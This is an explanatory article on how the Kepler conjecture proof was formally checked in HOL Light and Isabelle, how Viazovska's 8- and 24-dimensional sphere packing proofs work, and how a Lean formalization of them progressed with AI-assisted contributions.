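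The computer can avoid some cuts by using slopes. The slope of x − arctan x is at least 0.5 everywhere between 1 and 2, so the function is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − π/4 ≈ 0.215. That one value proves the function is positive throughout this range. In a six-dimensional box, if a function always rises in one direction, the computer only has to check the five-dimensional face where it is largest. If the function curves upwards in one direction, its largest value must be on one of two opposite faces, so checking those is enough.

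In a few of the inequalities, the function must be at most 0 throughout the box and equals 0 at one corner. Rounding makes these inequalities impossible to prove with intervals alone, so the computer calculates the corner value exactly. It then uses slopes to show that the function decreases away from the corner, and Taylor intervals to prove the inequality on the rest of the box.

### Why the arithmetic was slow

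A processor can add two numbers almost instantly, but HOL Light treats 7 + 5 = 12 as a theorem and has to derive it using the kernel's ten basic rules. Every sum and product in every Taylor interval needs a derivation like this. When HOL Light rounds a result, it also has to prove that the rounded number is above or below the true one.

Solovyev's doctoral thesis, *Formal Computations and Methods* (2013), presents the procedures for both the linear programs and the inequalities. To reduce the work HOL Light has to do, his programs do the trial and error outside it. A fast, unverified program works out where to cut each box and when to use a slope, and HOL Light then follows these instructions to build the proof. Another unverified program finds the smallest number of digits that each step needs, so that HOL Light doesn't spend time on unnecessary precision. As with the linear programs, a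 mistake outside HOL Light could make a proof fail but couldn't produce a false theorem.

He also made the arithmetic faster. HOL Light normally writes numbers in binary, but Solovyev's procedures can use a much larger base, such as 200. A number just under 40,000 has 16 digits in binary and two in base 200. By Solovyev and Hales's formulas, using base 200 makes addition about 7.6 times faster and multiplication about 58 times faster. HOL Light could look up sums and products of single digits in large tables of theorems it had already proved. It also saved intermediate results for reuse, and Solovyev rewrote some of the most used code to take as few logical steps as possible.

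Even with many of these improvements, Solovyev and Hales found in 2013 that HOL Light was 2,000 to 4,000 times slower than the equivalent C++ program. The tetrahedron inequality above took 8 seconds in C++ and more than four and a half hours in HOL Light. The C++ program could check all 985 inequalities in the collection at the time in about 10 hours, so they expected the formal check to take more than four years on a single computer.

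The final run took about 5,000 CPU hours, or seven months on one processor. The setup may explain part of the improvement. The 2013 tests ran inside a virtual machine on an Intel Core i5, while the final run used a compiled version of HOL Light on Microsoft's cloud. The 2013 forecast was also a rough estimate based on some of the easier inequalities.

Hales says that "hot spots", small boxes where a function is very close to 0, took up most of the time. With a margin as small as the tetrahedron's 0.0002, an interval has to be extremely narrow to prove anything, so the computer has to keep cutting the box into smaller ones.

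### How long the checks took

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Written part | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 CPU hours |

The team divided the boxes for the inequalities into smaller pieces, which made more than 23,000 inequalities, and checked them on 32 processor cores at once. Flyspeck's completion announcement gives the running time as about 156 hours, or six and a half days. In October 2014, a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands took 9,370 CPU hours over six days and gave identical results. A slower processor needs more CPU hours for the same work, so the higher figure doesn't mean that this run checked more.

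The five hours must cover only the written part, because Hales and colleagues give about 15 hours for the linear programs alone. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, cites them for the five-hour figure but says that it includes the linear programs. Adams's own run of the written part took about three and a half hours.

These are the times needed to check an existing formal proof, and making the check possible took much longer. Hales learned about interval arithmetic in 1993, and he and Ferguson spent much of 1995 to 1998 developing efficient ways to prove the inequalities. For Flyspeck, Hales then spent months changing the inequalities until an ordinary program could check them all in about 10 hours. He could do this because many different collections of inequalities would imply the Kepler conjecture. Solovyev's work on the formal version took additional time. Much of this effort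 went into fitting the calculation to the machines they had, so faster computers would have saved the team much more than a week.

### Joining the pieces

HOL Light can't pass a theorem from one session to another without proving it again, and the inequalities were proved in about 600 separate sessions. The team therefore wrote a modified version of HOL Light. Each session saved a fingerprint of every theorem it proved, a short code calculated from the theorem and all the definitions, types and axioms behind it. The modified version accepted a theorem without proof if it found a matching fingerprint. The fingerprint had to include the definitions because two sessions might use the same name for different things. This allowed the team to combine the theorems and confirm that none was missing, but the result depends on the modification being sound.

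The tame graph result was harder to bring into HOL Light because it was proved in Isabelle. The team translated by hand the statement that the list of tame graphs is complete, along with every definition it uses. The HOL Light proof assumes this statement without proving it. Hales calls the translation "the weakest link" in the whole project.

A mistake in the definition of "tame" could undermine the proof. If the HOL Light version accidentally allowed a graph that the Isabelle version excludes, the Isabelle proof would not cover that graph. The graph might then be missing from the list, in which case the linear programs would never rule it out. If the HOL Light version instead excluded a graph that the Isabelle version allows, the mistake would be harmless, because the team proved in HOL Light that any counterexample must satisfy the HOL Light definition.

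Such a mistake seems unlikely. The translation required copying definitions but no new mathematics, and both systems generated their list of graphs from the same file. Hales and colleagues also explain why a correctly translated statement must be true in HOL Light if it is true in Isabelle. The graphs have at most 15 nodes, so one could in principle write out the claim as a finite combination of yes-or-no conditions, which mean the same thing in both systems.

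In 2018, Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a second, partly automated translation. When Hales wrote his retrospective in 2022, somebody still needed to check that their translation agreed with his.

### Independent checks

HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and researchers have formally verified that it is correct. But HOL Light's proof scripts are programs written in OCaml, which has features that can bypass the kernel. To demonstrate this, Adams changed a power of 2 to a power of 4 in one of Flyspeck's trigonometric identities, which made it false. He then got HOL Light to accept it by using a function already in Flyspeck's files to disguise an ordinary piece of data as a theorem. Adams found no sign that anyone had used the trick in the real project. But Flyspeck had paid contributors a cash bounty for each lemma they proved, and Adams argues that an auditor should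 allow for dishonesty as well as honest mistakes.

He solved this by recording the basic logical steps of a proof and replaying them in another system, without running the original scripts. He did this for the written part of Flyspeck, about 1.3 billion steps. The replay took about six hours in HOL Zero, a simple proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy, and just over half an hour in a stripped-down HOL Light. Both replays produced the same theorem, with no extra axioms.

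The theorem replayed in HOL Zero takes all three calculations as assumptions, so Hales and colleagues' statement that the replay "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof" is too strong for the proof as a whole. Adams calls the replay a partial audit and points out that it wasn't independent, since he had worked on Flyspeck himself. For a full audit, someone would have to redo the tame-graph proof so that it didn't rely on running a translated program. Importing the 600 sessions into a single session might also take a month of computing.

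An auditor also has to check that the final theorem means what it should. To help with this, Hales and colleagues proved some familiar facts about the definitions it uses. For π, for instance, they proved that adding up the terms of

1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

gives a result that gets closer and closer to π/4, with an explicit limit on the error at each stage. If they had defined π wrongly, this proof would have failed.

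According to Hales, at least three groups (the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee) have checked every part of the verification, including the inequalities. Urban was also a member of the project. Rerunning the same software can reveal a failed job or a missing file, but it is less likely to reveal a flaw in the software.

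## Viazovska's proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions, 2016

Nobody has found a way to extend Hales's method to eight dimensions. Cohn explains that if one cuts eight-dimensional space into cells, the cells can have far too many shapes and meet in far too many ways. Maryna Viazovska, then at Humboldt University in Berlin, posted a proof that uses a different method on 14 March 2016. A week later she and four co-authors had a similar proof in 24 dimensions. Each proof bounds the density without analyzing how balls fit together. It constructs a single function with certain properties, and the bound then follows in a few lines.

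### A bound from one function

Those few lines were already known. In 2003, Cohn and Elkies, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, adapted a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. It uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves and measures how much of each wave it contains. For a function f that depends only on the distance from the origin, the transform f̂ is

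f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) cos(2π x·y) dx

where the integral runs over all of space and x·y is the sum of the products of the coordinates. The transform also depends only on the distance from the origin.

Suppose that f and f̂ both shrink quickly far from the origin, and that for some distance r:

- f(0) = f̂(0) = 1
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least r from the origin
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y

Cohn and Elkies proved that no packing can then have a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2, so a smaller r gives a better bound.

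In one dimension, the balls are intervals on a line. The function that falls linearly from 1 at the origin to 0 at distance 1, and stays at 0 beyond that, meets all three conditions with r = 1. Its transform is (sin πy / πy)², which is never negative because it is a square. The bound is the length of an interval of radius ½, which is 1. This bound is exact, since intervals can fill the whole line.

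It is enough to prove the bound for periodic packings, which repeat the same finite pattern in every cell of a grid, because their densities come as close as one likes to the greatest possible density. One can cut a huge cube out of any packing, remove the balls that stick out and repeat the rest, losing only a little density at the edges.

Suppose that each cell has volume V and contains N centres, v₁ to v_N, and that the balls have radius r/2. The proof uses the Poisson summation formula, which turns a sum of f over the points of a lattice into a sum of f̂ over the points of a second lattice, called its dual. If we apply it to the differences between centres, it becomes

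Σ f(x + vⱼ − vₖ) = (1/V) Σ f̂(t) · |e^(2πi v₁·t) + … + e^(2πi v_N·t)|²

The left-hand sum runs over all pairs of centres in a cell and all points x of the lattice, and the right-hand one over all points t of the dual lattice.

Each term on the left is the value of f at the difference between two centres. In N of the terms the two centres are the same, so each of these terms equals f(0) = 1. All the other differences are at least r long because the balls don't overlap, so f is zero or negative there. The left-hand side is therefore at most N. No term on the right is negative, so the right-hand side is at least its t = 0 term, N²/V. Therefore N²/V ≤ N, or N/V ≤ 1. This means there is at most one ball per unit of volume, so the density is at most the volume of one ball.

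The E8 packing has exactly one ball per unit of volume, with radius √2/2. Finding a function that meets the conditions in eight dimensions with r = √2 would therefore prove that E8 is optimal. The balls of the Leech lattice have radius 1, so in 24 dimensions the function would need r = 2. Mathematicians call such functions "magic functions".

Cohn and Elkies couldn't find functions that gave exact bounds, but a computer search produced some that came very close. Their bounds were too high by factors of only 1.000001 in eight dimensions and 1.0007071 in 24. Cohn and Kumar's *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices* (2009) later showed that no packing could be denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of more than 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰. But no approximation of this kind could close the gap. Cohn recalls worrying at first that someone else would find an easy solution, and later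 that he would die without knowing the answer.

Above two dimensions, the bound seems to be exact only in dimensions 8 and 24, so it couldn't have replaced Hales's case analysis in three dimensions.

### What happens at the lattice distances

The bound is exact only if every term that the proof discards is zero. Any magic function f must therefore be zero at every nonzero distance between points of the lattice, and its Fourier transform f̂ must be zero at every nonzero distance in the dual lattice. E8 is its own dual, so in that case the two sets of distances are the same.

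The distances between points in E8 are the square roots of the even numbers, so f and f̂ must both be zero at each of them. Since f can't be positive beyond √2, it must cross zero at √2 and then touch zero from below without crossing (a double root) at each later distance. Since f̂ can't be negative anywhere, it must touch zero from above at every distance, including √2, so all of these are double roots of f̂.

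A function f with the right roots is easy to write down if one ignores its Fourier transform f̂. But controlling both at once is very hard, because changing f anywhere can affect f̂ everywhere.

Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, avoided this difficulty by splitting the function into two parts:

f₊ = (f + f̂)/2 and f₋ = (f − f̂)/2

Transforming f twice gives f back, so the transform leaves f₊ unchanged and reverses the sign of f₋. Such functions are called eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. Since f = f₊ + f₋ and f̂ = f₊ − f₋, finding the two parts is enough to construct the magic function. Each part must also be zero at √2, √4, √6 and so on, but only one function has to be controlled at a time.

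The next step is to look for each part in the form

sin²(π|x|²/2) × ∫₀^∞ h(t) e^(−πt|x|²) dt

where |x| is the distance from the origin. The sine factor has a double root wherever |x|² is an even number, which takes care of the lattice distances. The integral is a mixture of bell curves of every width, and h(t) is the weight given to each one. What remains is to choose h so that the Fourier transform does the right thing.

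The transform turns each bell curve into another bell curve. In eight dimensions,

e^(−πt|x|²) becomes t⁻⁴ e^(−π|y|²/t)

so a wide curve becomes a narrow one and t becomes 1/t. This means that the values of h at t and 1/t must be related. The sine factor leads to a second condition, because

−4 sin²(π|x|²/2) = e^(πi|x|²) − 2 + e^(−πi|x|²)

If we write the bell curve as e^(πiz|x|²), with z = it, then multiplying it by e^(πi|x|²) replaces z with z + 1. We therefore need functions of a complex number z that behave predictably when z becomes z + 1 or −1/z. Number theorists had been studying such functions since the nineteenth century.

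### Modular forms

A modular form of weight k is a function F of a complex number z with positive imaginary part. It is differentiable in the complex sense, doesn't grow too fast, and satisfies two rules:

F(z + 1) = F(z) and F(−1/z) = zᵏF(z)

The first rule lets us write F as a power series in q = e^(2πiz). On the imaginary axis, where z = it, q is the real number e^(−2πt). For t ≥ 1, q is less than 1/535, so a few terms of the series are usually enough to calculate F accurately. For t < 1, we can use the second rule to replace t with 1/t.

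The simplest examples are Eisenstein series. To get the one of weight k, add up 1/(mz + n)ᵏ over all pairs of whole numbers m and n except (0, 0), then scale the result so that its first term is 1. The series of weights 4 and 6 are

E₄ = 1 + 240q + 2160q² + …

E₆ = 1 − 504q − 16632q² − …

The coefficients of E₄ count the points of the E8 lattice at each distance from a given lattice point, with 240 at distance √2, 2,160 at distance 2, and so on.

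For any given weight, every modular form is a combination of a finite number of basic ones. To prove that two forms are equal, it is therefore enough to compare a few coefficients. Anyone who formalizes the proof needs this fact, because the argument depends on many identities between forms. One of them is about the discriminant,

Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728 = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ …

The product on the right shows that Δ is never zero, so it is safe to divide by it.

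The Eisenstein series of weight 2 doesn't quite follow the second rule. It has an extra term:

E₂(−1/z) = z²E₂(z) − 6iz/π

Polynomials in E₂, E₄ and E₆ are called quasimodular forms. Cohn explains that ordinary modular forms aren't flexible enough to produce the +1 eigenfunction, and that adding E₂ gives just enough freedom. Viazovska's choice was

φ₀ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)²/Δ

For the −1 eigenfunction, she used theta functions, which are sums over whole numbers such as

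θ(z) = Σ e^(πin²z) = 1 + 2e^(πiz) + 2e^(4πiz) + …

One variant alternates the signs of the terms, and another replaces n with n + ½. The fourth powers of these three functions behave like modular forms of weight 2, except that the two rules swap them, sometimes with a change of sign. Viazovska combined them into a function called ψ_I, which supplies the weights for the −1 eigenfunction.

### Moving the paths of integration

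The weights in the mixture of bell curves grow like e^(2πt), so the integral is infinite unless |x| is greater than √2. But a function's Fourier transform depends on its values everywhere, so Viazovska needed another formula that works at every distance and agrees with the integral beyond √2.

She found it by treating the integral as one along a path in the complex plane. The three terms of the sine formula give three integrals along vertical lines, which start at −1, 0 and 1 and go up forever. By Cauchy's theorem, bending such a path doesn't change the integral as long as the function has no singularities in the region the path sweeps across. Viazovska bent the two outer paths so that all three pass through i and then go up together.

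On the shared part above i, most of the terms cancel. The rule for E₂ implies that

z²φ₀(−1/z) = z²φ₀(z) + zφ₁(z) + φ₂(z)

where φ₀, φ₁ and φ₂ don't change when z becomes z + 1. The three paths contribute this expression at z + 1, minus twice its value at z, plus its value at z − 1. The φ₁ and φ₂ terms cancel, and because (z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)² = 2, only 2φ₀(z) is left. This function shrinks fast enough for its integral to be finite at every distance.

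The result is a sum of four integrals, along paths from −1 to i, from 1 to i, from 0 to i and from i up to infinity. The Fourier transform replaces z with −1/z, which fixes i and swaps −1 with 1 and 0 with infinity. This exchanges the first integral with the second and the third with the fourth, so the sum is unchanged and the function is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue +1. The same argument with theta functions gives an extra minus sign, so the eigenvalue is −1.

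This takes a few pages in Viazovska's paper, and some steps take only a sentence, such as the remark that one can deform the paths. In a formal proof, each of these steps needs a theorem. The paths are infinitely long, and three of them start on the real line, where the modular forms aren't defined. The proof also changes the order of two integrals, which is allowed only if both shrink fast enough.

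### Two inequalities

Adding the two eigenfunctions in the right proportions gives the magic function f. Beyond √2, it equals

f(x) = (π/2160) sin²(π|x|²/2) ∫₀^∞ A(t) e^(−πt|x|²) dt

and f̂ is given by the same formula with B(t) in place of A(t), where

A(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²)ψ_I(it)

B(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²)ψ_I(it)

In A, the terms that grow like e^(2πt) add up and make the integral infinite at |x| = √2. This cancels one of the two roots of the sine factor there, so f crosses zero as it should. In B, those terms cancel each other, so f̂ keeps its double root and its formula works at every distance above zero.

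The sine factor and the bell curves are never negative, so the question about functions on eight-dimensional space reduces to two inequalities in one variable, A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 for every t > 0. The first ensures that f is never positive beyond √2, and the second ensures that f̂ is never negative.

Viazovska proved the inequalities with a short computer calculation. She treated t ≤ 1 and t ≥ 1 separately, so that a series converged quickly in each case. She kept the terms up to e^(−5π/t) for t ≤ 1 and e^(−5πt) for t ≥ 1, and bounded the total size of the terms she dropped. She then used interval arithmetic, as Hales and Ferguson had, to confirm that the terms she kept had the right sign and outweighed the dropped terms.

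The proof also shows that no other periodic packing is as dense as E8. Because A and B are never zero, f has no roots beyond √2 except at the E8 distances. Any equally dense periodic packing must therefore have only those distances between its centres, and Cohn and Elkies had already shown that such a packing must be E8. In three dimensions the densest periodic packing is not unique, and *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (de Laat and Vallentin, 2016) lists this among the difficulties of the three-dimensional problem.

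### Lee's algebraic proof

The constant 36/π² in the two inequalities looks arbitrary, and the numerical check doesn't explain it. Dan Romik later proved the inequalities without interval arithmetic, using the exact values of modular forms at z = i. Lee's *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* (2024) then gave a proof that also explains the constant.

Lee replaces t with 1/t and multiplies by Δ, which turns the inequalities into statements about two functions on the imaginary axis. F is (E₂E₄ − E₆)², and G is a polynomial in fourth powers of theta functions. The inequality for A becomes F + (18/π²)G > 0, which is easy because F and G are both positive. The inequality for B becomes

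F/G < 18/π² ≈ 1.82

At t = 1, for example, F/G is about 0.98. This inequality is reversed in Lee's introduction and in Hariharan and colleagues' paper on the formalization, although Lee's proof uses the correct version. The reversed version is false for every t, so nobody could have proved it in Lean.

The ratio F/G approaches 18/π² as t approaches 0, which is where the constant comes from. It remains to show that the ratio falls as t increases. If F′ means q times the derivative of F with respect to q, the ratio falls exactly when

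D = F′G − FG′

is positive. To prove this, Lee uses the Serre derivative, a modified derivative that subtracts a multiple of E₂ times the function:

∂D = D′ − (k/12)E₂D

Here k can be any fixed number. If ∂D is positive everywhere and D is positive for large t, then D is positive everywhere. This is because D divided by Δ^(k/12) can only get larger as t decreases, so it can never fall to zero. With k = 22,

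∂D = Δ(172,800·X·G + 640·H·F)

where X = q + 6q² + 12q³ + … and H is the fourth power of a theta function. Everything on the right is positive. For large t, D is positive too, because the series for F starts with a higher power of q than the series for G.

Checking the complicated-looking formula for ∂D only requires comparing polynomials, and Lee also gives proofs by hand. Lee's argument is much easier to formalize than Viazovska's calculation, which needs a proven bound on every coefficient of several infinite series. Hariharan and colleagues' blueprint uses Lee's argument for the inequalities, so the proof they formalized differs slightly from the one published in 2016.

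### From 8 to 24 dimensions

*The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) follows the same plan. The distances in the Leech lattice are 2, √6, √8 and so on, the same as in E8 but without √2. For f to cross zero at 2 instead of √2, the weights have to grow like e^(4πt), so the new functions have Δ² in the denominator instead of Δ.

The team found the formula for the +1 eigenfunction quickly because the possible numerators form a space of only five dimensions, which left five coefficients to determine. Cohn and Stephen Miller, another member of the team, had already used numerical approximations to guess that certain properties of the magic function were exact fractions, such as −14347/5460. The team chose the coefficients to match these guesses.

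One part of the argument is harder than before. The formula for f̂ now works only beyond √2, because B(t) grows like te^(2πt). At shorter distances, the team subtracted the fastest-growing terms for t ≥ 1 and dealt with them separately. This works if

B(t) > (t/39 − 10/(117π)) e^(2πt) for all t ≥ 1

so there are three inequalities to prove instead of two.

The team proved all three with exact arithmetic instead of interval arithmetic. They multiplied by Δ², which keeps the coefficients of the series from growing too quickly, and cut the series off at q⁵⁰. The terms they dropped add up to at most 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶. They then replaced π with fractions slightly above or below it, and replaced t with simple bounds in terms of q. This left polynomials with rational coefficients. A short program in the free algebra system PARI/GP confirmed that these polynomials never change sign, using Sturm's theorem to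 count their roots in an interval exactly.

Lee also proved these inequalities algebraically. The proofs of the first two are much like those in eight dimensions, with 432/π² as the limit of the ratio. The third is harder to prove because it mixes modular forms with ordinary powers and exponentials of t.

### How these proofs differ from Hales's

The two papers appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2017. Viazovska's is 25 pages long and the 24-dimensional one is 17, while the abridged version of Hales's proof took up 121 pages in the same journal. Flyspeck had to deal with thousands of inequalities and graphs by computer. Viazovska needed only two inequalities in one variable, and Lee's work later removed the need to check those numerically.

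The proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions are short partly because they rely on existing theory. Viazovska introduces modular forms in a few pages and refers readers to textbooks for the details. Her proof also assumes the Poisson summation formula, Cauchy's theorem and the basic theory of the Fourier transform. Hales's proof depends on much less outside theory, so most of the work of formalizing it was in the proof itself and its calculations.

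Someone formalizing Viazovska's proof with an empty library might have to write far more about modular forms and complex integrals than about sphere packing. But much of that work would be useful elsewhere, because number theorists use modular forms for many other problems. Flyspeck's lemmas about tame graphs have far fewer uses outside the Kepler conjecture.

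## The human Lean project, 2024 to early 2026

In November 2023, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gave a lecture at EPFL in Lausanne about teaching mathematics to computers. Viazovska, by then a professor there, attended, as did Sidharth Hariharan, an Imperial undergraduate on an exchange year who had learned about Lean from Buzzard. Buzzard introduced them at the reception, and Hariharan began to wonder whether he could learn the eight-dimensional proof from its author by formalizing it.

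They launched the project in March 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint. Hariharan, who later wrote his master's thesis on the project (*Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, 2025), says it read like a more detailed version of her paper.

Viazovska announced the project at a workshop in Edinburgh on 31 May 2024, and three people soon joined. Chris Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, was already adding modular forms to Mathlib. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, contributed the algebraic proof of the two inequalities, which the team chose over Viazovska's numerical proof. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, built much of the basic theory of packings. In August, Hariharan met Bhavik Mehta by chance at EPFL, and Mehta later supervised the thesis.

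The code stayed private for another year so that outside contributions wouldn't affect Hariharan's degree work. He submitted the thesis on 9 June 2025. Four days later, Viazovska announced at a workshop in Cambridge that the project was open to everyone, and Hariharan posted an invitation to volunteers in *Announcements* (2025). From October, some of them met weekly, in Pittsburgh and online, for "packathons".

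### What the team wanted

Viazovska's proof, unlike Hales's, had never been in doubt. For this reason, Avigad (2026) calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless" in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. Avigad, who supervises Hariharan's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, says the participants wanted to understand Viazovska's results better and to build libraries for later work. Hariharan also wanted to test Lean on a recent, celebrated result and to finish much faster than Flyspeck had.

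The team wanted to build a good library, so it didn't always take the shortest route to the theorem. The Cohn-Elkies bound needs the Poisson summation formula in eight dimensions, but Mathlib only had a version for sums over the integers. In Hariharan's thread *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (2025), Moritz Doll, who had written some of the relevant parts of Mathlib, suggested a "rather slick" proof and said Mathlib already had almost everything it needed. Hariharan replied that the team was following a textbook proof instead. That proof required more supporting results, but they looked like useful additions to Mathlib.

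### The definitions and the main theorem

By the time of Gauss's final run, people had written every definition needed to state the theorem. Some of these definitions contain proofs. To define the E8 packing, for instance, the team had to give the centres and a minimum distance of √2, then prove that no two centres are closer than that. The proof is short on paper because the distances between points of E8 are square roots of even numbers.

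The team defined E8 as a periodic packing, so the definition also had to specify the lattice along which the packing repeats. For E8, this lattice is the set of sphere centres.

The project calls the best density in each dimension the "sphere packing constant", and its main theorem is

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
  SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The statement doesn't mention π⁴/384, which comes from a separate calculation of E8's density. In the project's main code, the proof of this theorem was still a `sorry`.

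### Modular forms

According to Hariharan and colleagues, the main things the team had to add to Lean's existing theory of modular forms were E₂, the discriminant Δ and the dimension formula, which gives the number of basic modular forms of each weight.

The team needed this formula to prove identities such as

Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728

Both sides have weight 12 and no constant term. According to the formula, any two such forms are multiples of each other, so it is enough to compare the coefficients of q. E₄³ begins 1 + 720q and E₆² begins 1 − 1008q, so their difference begins with 1728q. Dividing by 1728 gives q, which is also the first term of Δ.

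The usual proof of the dimension formula integrates around a region with a curved edge. Mathlib didn't support such integrals, so the team had to find a different proof. Birkbeck and David Loeffler, another Mathlib contributor, proved the key results the new proof relies on.

The team also proved Ramanujan's identities for the derivatives of Eisenstein series. If F′ again means q times the derivative of F with respect to q, they are

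E₂′ = (E₂² − E₄)/12

E₄′ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)/3

E₆′ = (E₂E₆ − E₄²)/2

Lee's proof of the inequalities takes derivatives of polynomials in these three series. The identities turn each derivative back into a polynomial, which Lean can handle with ordinary algebra. They also show that one of Lee's functions, (E₂E₄ − E₆)², equals 9(E₄′)², which is positive on the imaginary axis because E₄′ is positive there.

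Some of this work had already reached other users, since E₂ was by then part of Mathlib.

### Rectangular paths

A Lean definition of the magic function has to specify the paths for its integrals, which Viazovska's paper didn't need to do because any reasonable choice gives the same answer. Hariharan used paths made of horizontal and vertical lines because Mathlib's version of Cauchy's theorem covered only rectangles. His path from −1 to i goes up to −1 + i and then across. The path from 1 also has two pieces, so Viazovska's four integrals became six.

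The proof also needs to move vertical paths that go up forever, which a theorem about ordinary rectangles doesn't cover. Hariharan proved an extension for functions that shrink to zero high up in the plane. Suppose that one path goes straight up from the point a and another goes straight up from b, at the same height. Then

integral up from a = integral from a across to b + integral up from b

provided that both vertical integrals exist and the function has no singularities between the paths. To prove this, one applies Mathlib's theorem to a rectangle with a and b as its lower corners and lets its height grow. The integral along the top side shrinks to zero, which leaves the other three sides.

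With six integrals instead of four, there were more bounds to prove. Hariharan had already written a bound for a triangular path, but he reorganized the work so that similar integrals could have nearly identical proofs. Even simple steps needed care. Lean gives an integral that doesn't exist the value 0, so before concluding that the smaller of two positive functions has the smaller integral, one must prove that the larger function has an integral. Some of these proofs were still sorries in Hariharan's thesis.

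The choice of definitions also caused trouble later. In December 2025, a group at ItaLean, a workshop in Bologna, worked on the formula that gives the magic function its double roots. Tito Sacchi, a student at the University of Pavia who led this work, reported in Monticone's thread *Projects* (2025) that it was "quite painful". The definitions and the extended Cauchy theorem described the paths differently, so Sacchi needed an extra change of variables to connect them.

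### A tactic for complex numbers

Calculations with complex numbers were slow to write because Lean's usual tactics could not do them. The tactic norm_num can prove that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, but it couldn't prove that

(1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2

Since i·i·i = −i, the left-hand side is (1 + i)(1 − i), which is 2.

Heather Macbeth, who was running a seminar at Imperial on writing tactics, designed a tactic called norm_numI, which Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie helped to program. It breaks an expression into its smallest parts and writes each one as a real part plus an imaginary part. It then combines them using the rules for adding and multiplying complex numbers, producing a proof at every stage. This leaves two real expressions, which norm_num can simplify.

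Another new tactic, tendsto_cont, finds the limit of an expression from the limits of its parts. As z goes up the imaginary axis, E₂, E₄ and E₆ all approach 1, so (E₂E₄ − E₆)² approaches (1 × 1 − 1)² = 0. A mathematician would write this down without comment, but in Lean each such limit had needed a separate argument.

### The missing proofs

The biggest gap was the proof that the two parts of the magic function are eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform. The transform replaces z with −1/z, which should turn the integral from −1 to i into the one from 1 to i. The match is exact if both paths are quarters of the unit circle, because −1/z then reflects one onto the other. But with the rectangular paths, the substitution bends the two straight pieces between −1 and i into arcs that meet at (1 + i)/2, and these don't match the straight pieces between 1 and i.

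The team therefore needed a version of Cauchy's theorem that would let them replace two sides of a square with a quarter circle. When Hariharan met Hales in Pittsburgh in March 2025, Hales first asked how the team would manage without the Jordan curve theorem, which Flyspeck had formalized but Lean still lacked. A general version of Cauchy's theorem uses the Jordan curve theorem to define the inside of a loop. Hariharan could avoid that theorem because the region here is easy to describe as the points inside the square but outside the circle.

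Proving the theorem for that region was still difficult. One idea was to approximate the quarter circle with a staircase, apply the rectangle theorem to each step and make the steps ever smaller. Hariharan found it hard even to define such a sequence of staircases in Lean. The path also ends on the real line, where the modular forms aren't defined. The function being integrated approaches zero there because the path meets the line at a right angle, but this too needs a formal proof.

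In June 2025, Buzzard asked in Massot's thread *Complex analysis* (2025) whether the project still needed this result. Birkbeck replied that it did, but that Macbeth had explained how to get it. The team still had no formal proof of the eigenfunction property when Gauss began its final run.

Another gap was the proof that the magic function shrinks fast enough. It has to be a Schwartz function, which means it is smooth and, along with all its derivatives, shrinks faster than any inverse power of the distance. Viazovska proves this for functions of a single variable r, then replaces r with |x|² to get functions on eight-dimensional space. Mathlib had a theorem for this replacement, but it only applies to functions that shrink in both directions. Hariharan's bounds were functions like e^(−r), which grows rapidly when r is negative. This shouldn't matter, since |x|² is never negative, but it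 still needed a proof. Volunteers were still discussing how to prove it in January 2026.

The agenda for the packathon of 27 January lists other unfinished work: the Poisson summation formula, the existence of various integrals, and the proof that the best density is the same for periodic packings as for all packings. Sacchi's work on the double roots was still waiting for approval. The proof of the two inequalities was unfinished, although Lee had done much of the preparation.

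### Aristotle and other AI systems

In late October 2025, the AI company Harmonic invited the project's team to use Aristotle, its system for proving theorems in Lean. Within weeks, the project received several contributions written with Aristotle, most of them from Pietro Monticone, who had helped set up the project's website. Math, Inc. also began sending proofs written by an early version of Gauss.

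On 5 December, Hariharan wrote in *PRs* (2025) that the contributions made with both systems were "fantastic". But people had twice used AI to prove results someone else was already working on, so he asked contributors to check the list of proposed changes first.

The team had also planned to compare AI systems at the December workshop. The organizers would have given each system the project's code and the text of three unfinished proofs, with a limit on running time. They wanted to run the systems themselves to keep the test fair, but only one company was interested and able to take part, so the organizers postponed the comparison.

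More AI-assisted work followed. Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT who had developed a set of Lean skills for Anthropic's model Claude, proposed 36 changes in a few weeks. The maintainers had accepted 16 of them by the time they wrote the project's history. In January, Birkbeck used Claude with Freer's skills to prove a version of the residue theorem, which extends Cauchy's theorem to functions with singularities. Hariharan used Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 for the result about periodic packings.

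### Twenty thousand lines and six more months

The project had about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss's final run. In Hariharan's thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. identified the version that Gauss started from, so anyone can inspect it. AI systems probably wrote some of the code, since the maintainers had been accepting their contributions for months, but the project's history doesn't record how much.

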